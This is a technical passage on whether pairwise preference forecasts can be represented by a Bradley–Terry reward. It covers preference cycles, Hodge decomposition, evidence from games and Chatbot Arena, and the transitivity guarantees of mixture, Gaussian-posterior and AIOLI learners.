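Let g(x) be the log-odds that the forecaster gives to the first item. Assume that g is continuous and that the items' feature vectors fill a convex region with an interior, such as a solid ball. Now suppose that a Bradley–Terry reward exists. For three items a, b and c, let u = φ(a) − φ(b) and v = φ(b) − φ(c). The difference vector for a against c is u + v, and reward gaps add up, so

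g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v).

If b is in the interior of the region, u and v can be any two sufficiently short vectors. Setting u = v gives g(2u) = 2g(u). Similarly, repeated addition shows that multiplying a short vector by any fraction multiplies g by that fraction. Continuity extends this to all real multiples that stay short. So g is linear on short vectors, and g(x) = w·x for a single weight vector w.

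Suppose two items in the region differ by a long vector x. Because the region is convex, it contains the straight line between them, which we can divide into n short, equal steps. Each step adds w·x/n to the reward gap, so the total is again w·x.

The forecaster therefore predicts σ(w·x) for every pair, and its reward is w·φ(a) plus a constant. The argument does not limit the length of w, so a forecaster that always uses one w longer than B still has a reward, even though it is improper by definition. If a forecaster's log-odds are not linear in x, it has no Bradley–Terry reward on the region.

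The one-feature mixture from the previous section is an example. After one win, with B = 5, its log-odds are 1.40 at x = 1 and 0.94 at x = 0.5. For items with features 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the log-odds for the two adjacent pairs add up to 1.88, but the log-odds for the outer pair are 1.40, so the cycle sum is 0.48. The forecasts still rank these items by their feature and are strongly transitive. With several features, averaging over weight vectors can destroy the ranking too.

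The argument doesn't rule out nonlinear rewards, such as a neural network's, because the reward gap between two items then depends on both items' features and not only on the feature difference x. If the reward is the square of a single feature, the gap between items with features 3 and 2 is 5, while the gap between items with features 2 and 1 is 3. Both pairs have x = 1, so a forecaster that uses only x must give them the same probability.

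The argument also requires items that fill a region of feature space. One-hot features give only finitely many difference vectors, so a nonlinear g could satisfy all the cycle conditions by coincidence. In that case the learner's formula doesn't settle whether the probabilities come from one reward function, and the developer has to check the forecasts directly.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit converges to

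Pukdee and colleagues approach representability from the way the data arise. Their first condition restates the model: the odds on a against b must equal h(a)/h(b) for some positive function h, whose logarithm is then the reward. The second condition concerns the process that produces winners and losers. If, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two independent distributions p₊ and p₋, the preferences are always Bradley–Terry representable, with reward

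r(a) = ln(p₊(a)/p₋(a)).

Suppose the winner and loser are drawn independently. The winner is a, b or c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the loser is a, b or c with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Then a beats b with probability 0.6 × 0.3 and b beats a with probability 0.3 × 0.2, so the odds are 3 to 1 for a over b. The odds are 5 to 1 for b over c and 15 to 1 for a over c, which satisfies the cycle test because 3 × 5 = 15.

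Independence between winners and losers is sufficient but not necessary for the probabilities to come from one reward function. Pukdee and colleagues prove that any representable preferences could have come from some independent pair of distributions, even if the actual data did not. A developer can enforce independence by taking winners from a good generator and losers from a bad one. The reward then measures how much more often the good generator produces a response than the bad one, which is useful only if that difference reflects quality. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong when the winner is an edited version of the loser, because the two are then strongly dependent.

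When no reward function matches the true pairwise probabilities, fitting the Bradley–Terry model still produces one that approximates them. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimizing the log loss is the same as minimizing the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which is the extra log loss expected from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so two teams that ask the same judges about the same pairs in different proportions can get different rewards, even with unlimited data.

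They tested this on two sets of synthetic preferences over 16 items. One set followed the Bradley–Terry model. They altered the other so that no reward function could represent it, but kept the best-fitting reward the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to the target for both sets, with typical errors of 0.10 and 0.07, respectively. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second, down from 6.9 and 10.2 with 128 comparisons. More data brought the model closer to the best available reward, but most of the remaining error on the second set arose because no reward function could represent those preferences.

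*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, 2026) divides the extra log loss of a feature-based reward into two parts. The first arises because the features miss distinctions between responses, and the second because no scalar can rank all the distinguishable responses consistently. Richer features reduce the first part but increase the second, because separating responses that cruder features treat as identical can expose preference cycles.

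### Splitting log-odds into a reward part and a cyclic part

Any set of pairwise log-odds is the sum of a part that comes from a reward function and a cyclic part, a split called the combinatorial Hodge decomposition. When every pair counts equally, an item's reward is its average log-odds against all the items, counting zero for itself. The cyclic part is the remainder, and with three items it equals one third of the cycle sum for each pair.

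Xing gives an example in which this split reverses a ranking. The true rewards of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0. Judges have limited attention and notice some differences more easily than others, so the log-odds are the reward gap multiplied by a factor that varies from pair to pair. With a scale of 0.4, Xing's example gives the following numbers.

| Pair | Log-odds | Reward part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
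| a against b | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| b against c | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| a against c | 0.40 | 1.07 | −0.67 |

The majority is correct for every pair, but the reward part puts b above a, and so does a Bradley–Terry fit to the same probabilities. If judges see all three pairs equally often, a wins 60% of its comparisons, while b wins 64% because judges easily notice its advantage over c. The probabilities are moderately but not strongly transitive, so the guarantee from Tang and colleagues doesn't apply.

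The split also gives an estimate of how much log loss a scalar reward adds. Xing proves that when the log-odds are small, the best reward adds about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. The factor is one eighth because a small squared error is multiplied by half the curvature of the log loss, and that curvature is 1/4 at even odds.

For larger log-odds, the Bradley–Terry fit no longer equals the reward part. Okahara and colleagues explain that the fit minimizes errors in probability after the sigmoid has compressed large log-odds, so it doesn't recover the reward part exactly even when the set of comparisons is balanced. Their own model estimates the two parts separately and can attribute some of the cyclic part to measured features of the pair, such as the length ratio on the chatbot leaderboard.

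Comparison probabilities can pass the cycle test even if the reward they define doesn't measure what the developer cares about. If judges slightly favour familiar formatting, and this adds an amount to each item's score that depends only on that item, the log-odds still come from a reward, but that reward is quality plus familiarity. Xing proves that comparison probabilities alone can't separate the judges' values from their attention and habits, however many comparisons there are.

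### Cycles in the data and cycles in the forecasts

Cycles can come from the judges or from the learner. Dong points out that pooling annotators with different preferences can produce one. For example, one annotator may prefer a to b to c, a second b to c to a, and a third c to a to b. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three annotators prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. A single annotator can also produce a cycle if, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* suggests, different attributes dominate different comparisons.

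A learner can introduce inconsistencies on its own. The hedging learner in the first section forecast 0.88, 0.73 and 0.90, so its log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.0 + 1.0 − 2.2 = 0.8, although the judge's sum to zero. Conversely, a reward model trained on the three annotators above would give a, b and c equal rewards, so its forecasts would be consistent and show none of the disagreement.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that reward models with several dimensions, such as separate scores for honesty and style, usually remain transitive because they combine the scores into one number for the final decision. Models that take both responses as input can represent cyclic preferences.

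A developer can calculate a learner's cycle sum exactly from three forecasts, but finding a cycle in the judges' preferences takes many comparisons of the same pairs and a test for sampling noise. Removing a cycle can improve the learner's forecasts if the learner introduced it, but discards real information about the judges' choices if they share it.

### Evidence from games

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, seven from games and sports and one from Chatbot Arena. They split each dataset in half at random, fitted scores to the first half, and added each player's score as an extra feature in a new regression on the second half. The second regression already fits its own score for every player, so the extra features shouldn't help if the model is correct. They helped significantly in six datasets. On the other two, Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone (a digital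 card game), this test did not reject the model, but a second version with features designed to detect cycles did.

These rejections don't establish that the preferences are cyclic. The test assumes that each player has a fixed strength, but Tang and colleagues found that strengths change over time. A curve other than the sigmoid could also cause a rejection. Tang and colleagues note that testing for a ranking directly is hard because most pairs of players never meet.

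Forecasts of the next result better show how much the misfit matters. Tang and colleagues compared Elo with two systems that can represent cycles. Elo2k gives each player a vector instead of one score, and the pairwise system uses each pair's past win rate. The table gives the average log loss for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Average games per competitor | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
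| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 52 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Elo had a lower loss than both alternatives everywhere in the table except on Hearthstone, whose 27 competitors are types of card deck. On chess and Go, Elo2k beat plain Elo, but TrueSkill, another system with one score per player, beat both. Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the total loss into the loss of the best fixed model and the regret. A richer model lowers the first part but has more to learn, so the extra regret outweighs the better fit when there are few games per player. In simulations with transitive preferences that did not follow Bradley–Terry, Elo did well with sparse data but lost to the richer systems when data were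 plentiful.

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, reach a different result for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. Their model estimates log-odds for every pair and penalizes complicated patterns. It predicted 76.6% of held-out results correctly, compared with 71.3% for the Bradley–Terry model. In professional tennis, the Bradley–Terry model was slightly better, with 65.8% correct compared with 65.2% for theirs. Lee and Chen suggest that tennis allows fewer distinct strategies and that players with an obvious weakness can't succeed professionally.

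The two StarCraft results may differ partly because of timing. Tang and colleagues predicted each game from earlier ones, whereas Lee and Chen, whose model ignores dates, held out matches at random and so trained on some matches played after the ones they predicted. If players' strengths changed, a model with separate log-odds for each pair could learn how strong two players were during the period when they met, which would look the same as a real effect of how their styles match up.

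Lee and Chen also report that 70% of the triples of StarCraft players violate strong stochastic transitivity. A triple can violate this condition without being a cycle, so fewer than 70% may be cycles. They tested the condition on fitted probabilities, and the model had to infer nearly all of these because only 1.9% of the pairs of players in the training data had ever met.

If the three log-odds in a triple were independent random numbers, symmetric around zero, 75% of triples would violate strong transitivity (calculated here), slightly more than the 70% in the fitted model. A quarter would be cycles, and only a third of the rest would have their largest gap between the top and bottom items, as strong transitivity requires. The higher accuracy is therefore better evidence for real match-up effects than the 70% violation rate.

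### Evidence from chatbot votes and language-model judges

Xing measured the cyclic part in Chatbot Arena votes. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the largest connected group had 32 models, 74 compared pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by votes. To see how much of that share could come from sampling noise, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2%.

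The departure is real but small. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 that the one-eighth rule predicts. After a rough correction for noise, the loss is about 0.0013 bits, or 0.0009 in the natural-logarithm units of the table above, where Elo's loss on the Arena is 0.66. A loss this small helps explain how tests on the Arena data can reject the Bradley–Terry model even though richer systems predict no better than Elo.

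The evidence is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side: the p-value on the same pairs is then 0.06. Xing also cautions that the votes combine many prompts and voters. One model may beat another on coding prompts and lose to it on poetry, so a cycle between models can appear even if every voter has a consistent reward for individual responses.

Developers also use language models as judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures how consistently GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, compares the answers of three other models in four scenarios. The judge was non-transitive in all four, and generally more so when the models it compared were closer in performance. Two scenarios had the same share of non-transitive judgements but different scores on a second measure that uses the strength of each preference, so counting cycles alone misses some of the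 inconsistency. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less consistent throughout. *ELSPR* (2025) cites earlier work that tried six prompt templates with limited improvement. Both GPT models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how consistent current models are.

If cycles occur mainly among answers of similar quality, they do little harm, since any of the answers would be an acceptable choice. Xing's model gives a reason for caution, because judges also split evenly when a large difference is hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The choices alone can't separate these two cases, but response times might. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response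 times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. These were perceptual judgments, though, not preferences between chatbot answers.

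## What three improper predictors do to the ranking

The mixture predictor can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, but such cycles are always weak. A mixture with a Gaussian posterior always produces a ranking, and so does AIOLI. In general, none of the three satisfies the cycle test from the previous section, because their log-odds are not linear in the difference vector.

Each calculation below uses forecasts for several pairs made from the same learner state, which is what a developer needs when ranking a batch of responses. The state is held fixed because even a proper learner's weights change between rounds, so its forecasts from different rounds can contradict each other. The calculations are derived here except where a source is named.

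### Averaging consistent rewards can create a cycle

Suppose the posterior puts equal probability on three weight vectors, which give a, b and c these rewards:

| Weight vector | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Each weight vector ranks the items consistently, and the mean reward of every item is 2. The gap between a and b is 2, −4 and 2 under the three vectors, so the mixture's forecast that a beats b is

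(σ(2) + σ(−4) + σ(2))/3 = (0.881 + 0.018 + 0.881)/3 = 0.593.

The gaps for b against c and for c against a are the same three numbers in different orders. The mixture therefore assigns probability 0.593 to each of three preferences: a over b, b over c, and c over a.

The mean gap is zero for every pair, but the mean probability is above one half because the sigmoid flattens for large gaps. A gap of 2 puts the probability 0.38 above one half, while a gap of −4 puts it only 0.48 below. Two moderate preferences for a therefore outweigh one strong preference for b. This is the same Condorcet cycle as in the previous section, with weight vectors in place of the three annotators.

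The cycle can occur even when the mean rewards are not exactly tied. If a's reward is 0.3 higher under every weight vector, the forecasts become 0.614 for a over b, 0.593 for b over c and 0.568 for c over a. The mixture still favors c over a, although a now has the higher mean reward.

A cycle can arise with one feature and two possible weights. Let w be 1 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4, and let three items have features 0, 1 and 2. When two items differ by 1, the mixture gives the item with the lower feature a 0.542 probability of winning. When they differ by 2, it gives the item with the higher feature a 0.529 probability of winning. So item 0 is favored over item 1, item 1 over item 2, and item 2 over item 0.

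The preference reverses as the feature difference grows. When the difference is small, the sigmoid is nearly linear, so the forecast depends on the mean weight, which is −0.6, and favours the lower feature. When the difference is large, each weight gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the forecast approaches the share of the posterior that favours the higher feature, which is 60%.

Models designed to represent cycles are usually hard to fit. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that a model cannot produce a cycle if its log-likelihood is concave in the items' parameters, however many parameters each item has. The theorem requires mild conditions on how the model treats shifts and rescaling. The mixture predictor avoids the fitting difficulty because each of its weight vectors defines an ordinary logistic regression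 with a concave log-likelihood, and the cycle appears only when the learner averages the regressions' probabilities.

### A cycle in the mixture algorithm

The posteriors above are invented. In *Logistic Regression*, Foster and colleagues start from a uniform distribution on the ball of radius B, and only past outcomes can change its shape. With three features, their algorithm can still produce a cycle.

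Suppose the features are scores for accuracy, clarity and detail. The learner has seen three comparisons, with difference vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the first item won each time. It now has evidence that more of each feature is better, but no evidence about which feature matters most. Three new responses arrive:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
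| b | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The difference vectors are (−2, 1, 1) for a against b, (1, −2, 1) for b against c and (1, 1, −2) for c against a. They sum to zero, as differences around a loop always do. Relabelling the features turns each comparison into the next, and the posterior is symmetric in the three features, so the three forecasts are equal for every B. Unless they equal one half, the preferences they imply form a cycle.

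The forecast is easiest to calculate when B is large. In the limit that Di Gennaro and colleagues describe, the forecast is the share of the directions of w consistent with the three past outcomes that favour the first item. The limit is the same for the uniform starting distribution as for their Gaussian one, because both give every direction the same density. The directions that agree with the past outcomes have three positive components, so they cover an eighth of the sphere, a solid angle of π/2.

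1. A weight vector favours b over a when 2w₁ > w₂ + w₃.
2. Within the eighth of the sphere, the directions that satisfy this condition form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0)/√5 and (1, 0, 2)/√5.
3. If u, v and t are unit vectors pointing to the corners of a triangle, its solid angle Ω satisfies tan(Ω/2) = |u·(v × t)|/(1 + u·v + v·t + t·u). Here the right-hand side is 0.8/2.094 = 0.382, so Ω is 0.730.
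4. Dividing by π/2 gives 0.465, the share of directions that favour b.

The remaining 0.535 favour a. The algorithm therefore forecasts 0.535 for a over b, for b over c and for c over a. For large but finite B, the forecast is lower by roughly 3.3/B², so it is about 0.53 at B = 20.

The cycle comes entirely from the learner's uncertainty about the relative weights. The past comparisons contained no cycle, and any judge who gives all three features positive weights would most likely have picked the same three winners. Any such judge ranks a, b and c consistently, so the cycle is not evidence that the judge's preferences are inconsistent.

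With two features, this limit cannot produce a cycle. The directions consistent with the past comparisons form an arc of a circle. When a line through the circle's centre cuts the arc in two, the larger piece always contains the arc's midpoint. Most of the directions therefore order each pair of items the same way as the weight vector at the midpoint, which ranks all items consistently.

### How strong a mixture's cycle can be

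A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. Such a distribution has a single peak, and its tails fall at least as fast as an exponential. The uniform distribution on a ball and the Gaussian are log-concave. Each past comparison multiplies the density by σ(w·x), where x is the winner's features minus the loser's, and the logarithm of this factor is concave in w. Either algorithm's posterior is therefore log-concave after any sequence of comparisons.

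This limits how far the forecasts can depart from the posterior mean reward, which is the average of w·φ(a) over the posterior. If a's mean reward is at least as high as b's, the mixture gives a at least 1/e, or 0.368, against b. The proof has four steps:

1. The sigmoid σ(z) is the probability that a logistic random variable L falls below z. The mixture's forecast is therefore the probability that L < w·x, with w drawn from the posterior and L drawn independently.
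2. Let Z = w·x − L. The forecast is the probability that Z is positive. Since L has mean zero, the mean of Z equals the mean reward gap, which is zero or more.
3. Both w and L have log-concave distributions. Linear combinations of independent log-concave variables are log-concave, so Z is too.
4. By Grünbaum's inequality, a log-concave variable exceeds its mean with probability at least 1/e. Because the mean of Z is not negative, Z is positive with at least that probability.

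Grünbaum's original inequality is geometric. If a plane cuts a solid convex body through its centre of mass, neither piece can be very small. In *Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures*, Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues (2025) give a short proof of the version for probability distributions, and credit its log-concave case to Lovász and Vempala. Let F(t) be the probability that a log-concave variable Y falls below t. Then ln F is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the mean of Y is at least the average of ln F(Y). That average is −1, because F(Y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and ln u averages −1 over that interval. Y therefore falls below its mean with probability at least 1/e. Applying this result to −Y gives the same bound for exceeding the mean.

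The bound on a single forecast implies that every cycle, however long, contains at least one preference with probability at most 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The mean reward cannot fall at every step around a cycle, because the path ends where it began. So at some step, the item the mixture prefers has a mean reward no higher than the other item's. By the bound, the mixture gives the other item a probability of at least 1/e, which leaves at most 1 − 1/e for the preferred item.

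A forecast of 0.632 corresponds to log-odds of 0.54, or 94 Elo points. All forecasts above this level favor the item with the higher posterior mean reward, so they cannot contradict each other. Below it, a mixture may give the item with the lower mean reward a better than even chance of winning.

Fradelizi and colleagues also show that, in one dimension, Grünbaum's inequality becomes an equality only when the distribution is exponential, with all its probability on one side of a sharp edge. The variable Z always contains logistic noise and has no such edge, so a mixture can approach the bound but never reach it.

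The bound is tighter for a small number of features if B is large and some weight vector fits every past outcome. The logistic noise is then negligible, and the posterior from the uniform start, after dividing w by B, is nearly uniform on a convex body. By Grünbaum's original inequality, any cut through the centroid of a convex body in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of its volume on each side. The cap on the weakest link is therefore 0.556 for two features, 0.578 for three and 0.623 for 20. The three-feature cycle above, at 0.535, is below its cap.

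This argument requires log-concavity. Doubling the rewards in the opening example to 8, 4 and 0, in rotation, raises every link of the cycle to 0.655, which exceeds 0.632. That posterior is not log-concave because it consists of three separate points. As the rewards grow further, each link approaches two thirds.

Averaging the probabilities of several separately trained reward models can also produce a cycle of preferences. With ten models and ten items, in the worst case each item is preferred to the next, and the last to the first, with probability close to 0.9. Bayesian averaging over a neural network's weights isn't guaranteed to avoid cycles either, because the posterior can have many peaks.

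### The same bound in voting

A mixture predictor resembles an election in which the weight vectors are voters. The share of voters who prefer a to b corresponds to the predicted probability that a beats b. Economists found the same limit for elections in the 1980s.

In a blog post on voting, MacIver (2017) explains why requiring a larger majority does not rule out cycles in general. Suppose there are N candidates and N equal groups of voters, and each group's ranking is the previous group's shifted cyclically by one place. Each candidate then beats the next with a share of 1 − 1/N, and the last beats the first with the same share. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) write in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that cycles are possible under any rule short of unanimity.

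Caplin and Nalebuff avoid this problem by restricting individual preferences and their distribution across the electorate, so that voters' attitudes are similar enough for a required majority of 64% to suffice. That figure is 1 − 1/e, rounded up to a whole percentage. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, say the result guarantees a unique winner and no voter cycles. They also report that medieval Venice elected its doge under a procedure dating from 1268 whose required majority agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

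The posterior mean reward plays the same role in the learner's problem as the average voter's preferences do in an election. The learner's problem adds only the logistic noise L, which makes each weight vector like a voter whose choice is probabilistic. Because L is log-concave, adding it doesn't change the limit.

A different limit applies when each item's reward is an independent random variable. Makhijani and Ugander cite a 1965 result by Trybuła on how strong the weakest link of a cycle can then be. The maximum is 0.618 for three items and two thirds for four, and it rises towards three quarters as the number of items grows. The limit for log-concave mixtures is lower for four or more items, even though the rewards in a mixture can be correlated.

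The four-item maximum comes from Efron's dice, a set of four in which each die beats the next two thirds of the time. One die has four sides showing 4 and two showing 0, and the next shows 3 on every side. The second die has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.67, but wins only a third of the time, which is less than 1/e. This is possible because the first die's values form two separate groups, which can't happen with a log-concave distribution.

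The limit of 0.632 still allows cycles as strong as some found in real competitions. Makhijani and Ugander fitted a cycle-permitting model to about 25,000 matches between 35 characters in the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*. In the strongest three-way cycle, the lowest of the three fitted win probabilities was 0.59. But the mixture won't reliably reproduce such a cycle, because each of its weight vectors ranks the characters consistently, and its own cycles depend on the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

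### Gaussian posteriors always give a ranking

When many comparisons have determined every feature's weight fairly well, the posterior is usually close to a Gaussian, and statisticians often replace it with one to simplify the calculations. If the Gaussian has mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the reward gap for a pair with difference vector x is normally distributed with mean μ = m·x and variance v = x·Σx.

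The normal distribution of w·x is symmetric about its mean μ, and the logistic noise L is symmetric about zero, so Z = w·x − L is symmetric about μ. Z is therefore positive with probability above one half exactly when μ is positive. This means the mixture always gives the item with the higher mean reward m·φ(a) a better than even chance of being preferred. Its forecasts satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so they cannot form a cycle.

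This argument holds for any posterior that is symmetric about its mean. Makhijani and Ugander use a similar argument for models in which each item's utility is a fixed number plus noise that is independent and identically distributed across items. The difference between two noise terms is symmetric, so the fixed numbers determine the ranking.

A real posterior is only approximately symmetric. For mild asymmetry, the median of Z differs from its mean by about a sixth of the skewness times the standard deviation. If the skewness is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 2, the mixture can rank two items differently from the mean reward only when their mean rewards differ by less than about 0.1, so cycles can occur only among items that are almost tied.

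The Gaussian approximation is less reliable for reward models with thousands of features and only a few times as many comparisons. This probably applies to the models that Pukdee and colleagues trained on Llama's internal states, because some weight vector is likely to fit nearly all the training pairs. The posterior would then look more like the sharp-edged region in the three-feature example than a Gaussian.

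### Moderate but not strong transitivity

Gaussian mixtures satisfy moderate transitivity as well. This is easiest to see with Thurstone's model, which replaces the sigmoid with Φ, the distribution function of a standard normal variable. The mixture's forecast is then exactly

Φ(μ/√(1 + v)).

Uncertainty about the reward gap shrinks it towards zero without changing its sign. A mean gap of 1 gives a forecast of 0.84 when v = 0 and 0.62 when v = 9.

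He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study the family of models to which this formula belongs. In a moderate utility model, the probability that a beats b is

F((u(a) − u(b))/d(a, b)),

where u gives each item a value, F is increasing, with F(−z) = 1 − F(z), and d measures how different two items are. The function d must be a distance in the mathematical sense. In particular, it must satisfy the triangle inequality, so that d(a, c) is at most d(a, b) + d(b, c).

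For the Gaussian mixture, u is the mean reward and d is √(1 + v). If we add an independent normal error with variance one half to each item's reward, √(1 + v) is the standard deviation of the difference between two noisy rewards. Standard deviations of differences satisfy the triangle inequality, so d is a distance. He and Natenzon list this model, the covariance probit, as one of their examples.

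Moderate transitivity follows in one line. Suppose the ratio of gap to distance is at least k for both a over b and b over c, where k is zero or more. Then

u(a) − u(c) ≥ k·d(a, b) + k·d(b, c) ≥ k·d(a, c),

so the ratio for a over c is at least k too. He and Natenzon credit this direction to Halff (1976) and prove the converse, that any moderately transitive probabilities on a finite set of items have this form. (Their definition of moderate transitivity is slightly stricter about ties.)

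With the sigmoid, the forecast has no such simple formula, but moderate transitivity still holds. Choose a forecast p above one half, and let h(s) be the mean gap needed to reach p when the standard deviation of the gap is s. Two facts about h are enough:

- h(s) rises with s, because more uncertainty pulls forecasts towards one half.
- h(s)/s falls as s rises, because the logistic noise becomes smaller relative to s.

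The second fact implies that h(s₁ + s₂) ≤ h(s₁) + h(s₂). If the forecasts for a over b and b over c are both at least p, the mean gap between a and c is at least h(s₁) + h(s₂), and its standard deviation is at most s₁ + s₂. The forecast for a over c is therefore also at least p.

Strong transitivity can fail. Suppose the gap between a and b has mean 1 and variance 0, and the gap between b and c has mean 0.1 and variance 9. The gap between a and c then has mean 1.1 and variance 9.

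| Pair | Mean gap | Variance of the gap | Forecast with the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| b over c | 0.1 | 9 | 0.51 |
| a over c | 1.1 | 9 | 0.62 |

Strong transitivity requires a probability of at least 0.73 for a over c. The learner's prediction for this pair is less confident, even though its mean gap is the largest, because c is so different from the other two. For example, a could be b with an error corrected, while c takes a completely different approach.

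Human choices often have the same pattern. He and Natenzon retell an example attributed to the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child clearly prefers a bicycle with a bell to the same bicycle without one, but still can't decide between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least as often as over the plain bicycle.

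In a 1969 experiment, people had to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. People chose it 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the shapes were different. The two equal rectangles each won half of their comparisons with each other, so strong transitivity would require 85% in both cases. Female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls also violated strong transitivity. They preferred call B to A in 63% of trials and A to C in 84%, but B to C in only 69%.

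The learner's forecasts resemble these choices but have a different cause. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the learner's uncertainty shrinks with more relevant comparisons, and the violations of strong transitivity disappear. The people in the rectangle experiment violated it because they found some shapes harder to compare, so more data would only confirm the pattern.

He and Natenzon cite a theorem by Tversky and Russo that strong transitivity holds exactly when the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on a single score for each, rising with the first item's score and falling with the second's. The Gaussian mixture therefore needs a distance between items as well as a reward for each.

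Moderate transitivity is still restrictive. For three items with a known ranking and no equal probabilities, there are six ways to order the three forecasts by size, and moderate transitivity allows four of them. According to He and Natenzon, it allows fewer than a quarter of the possible orders for four items and fewer than one in 17 for five.

Recovering the distance from the forecasts alone is harder. In *Imperfect discrimination, similarity, and stochastic transitivity*, Caliari shows that in related models the function measuring similarity can violate the triangle inequality unless the probabilities are strongly transitive. A developer with a Gaussian posterior doesn't have this problem, because the posterior's covariance matrix gives the uncertainty for every pair directly.

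### AIOLI ranks items by one linear reward

AIOLI chooses its weight vector after seeing the pair, so it may use a different one for every pair. Even so, the definitions in *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* imply that AIOLI never produces a cycle.

For each pair, AIOLI minimizes a quadratic function of w, which summarizes the past rounds and the penalty on large weights, plus the loss of the current pair with each possible label. Let w̄ be the weight vector that minimizes the quadratic part alone. It depends only on the past, so it is the same for every pair in a given round. The forecast then follows from three steps:

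1. Apart from a constant, the quadratic part equals (w − w̄)·A(w − w̄), where the matrix A adds up the curvature from the penalty and the past rounds.
2. Let ŷ = w·x be the log-odds of the forecast. The derivative of the two added losses with respect to ŷ is σ(ŷ) − σ(−ŷ), which equals tanh(ŷ/2). At the minimum, the gradient of the whole sum is zero, so 2A(w − w̄) + tanh(ŷ/2)x = 0.
3. Solving for w and taking the dot product with x gives

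ŷ + (q/2)·tanh(ŷ/2) = s, where s = w̄·x and q = x·A⁻¹x.

Here s is the reward gap under w̄, and q measures how uncertain the learner is about the direction x. If q is close to zero, ŷ is close to s. A larger q pulls ŷ towards zero.

Both terms on the left have the same sign as ŷ, so ŷ must have the same sign as s. AIOLI therefore gives the higher probability to whichever item has the higher reward under w̄, for any past comparisons and any number of features, so its forecasts always satisfy weak transitivity. The mixture has a better regret guarantee but needs far more computation, and it does not guarantee weak transitivity.

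The vector w̄ is not one that a proper learner would be allowed to use, because it can be longer than B.

### AIOLI can violate moderate transitivity

Suppose three items a, b and c each have one feature, with values 0.5, 0 and −0.5 respectively. Let B = 10, and let the penalty λ|w|² have λ = 1/B² = 0.01. The bound R in the formulas, which here limits the length of the difference vectors, is 1. In the first comparison, a beats c.

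AIOLI had forecast one half, so the slope of the loss was −0.5. The curvature factor for that round was 1/(1 + BR) = 1/11, which gives A = 0.01 + ½ × (1/11) × 0.25 = 0.0214 and w̄ = 0.25/0.0214 = 11.7.

| Pair | Difference x | s | q/2 | Log-odds ŷ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.5 | 5.85 | 5.85 | 1.74 | 0.85 |
| b over c | 0.5 | 5.85 | 5.85 | 1.74 | 0.85 |
| a over c | 1 | 11.7 | 23.4 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

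Moderate transitivity requires at least 0.85 for a over c. AIOLI is less confident about this pair, which it has seen, than about the other two, which it has not. The violation becomes larger as B increases, while the mixture that starts from a uniform distribution on [−B, B] satisfies strong transitivity on the same data:

| B | AIOLI, adjacent pairs | AIOLI, a over c | Mixture, adjacent pairs | Mixture, a over c |
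|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

As B grows without limit, AIOLI's forecast approaches 1 for the adjacent pairs but only 0.75 for a over c.

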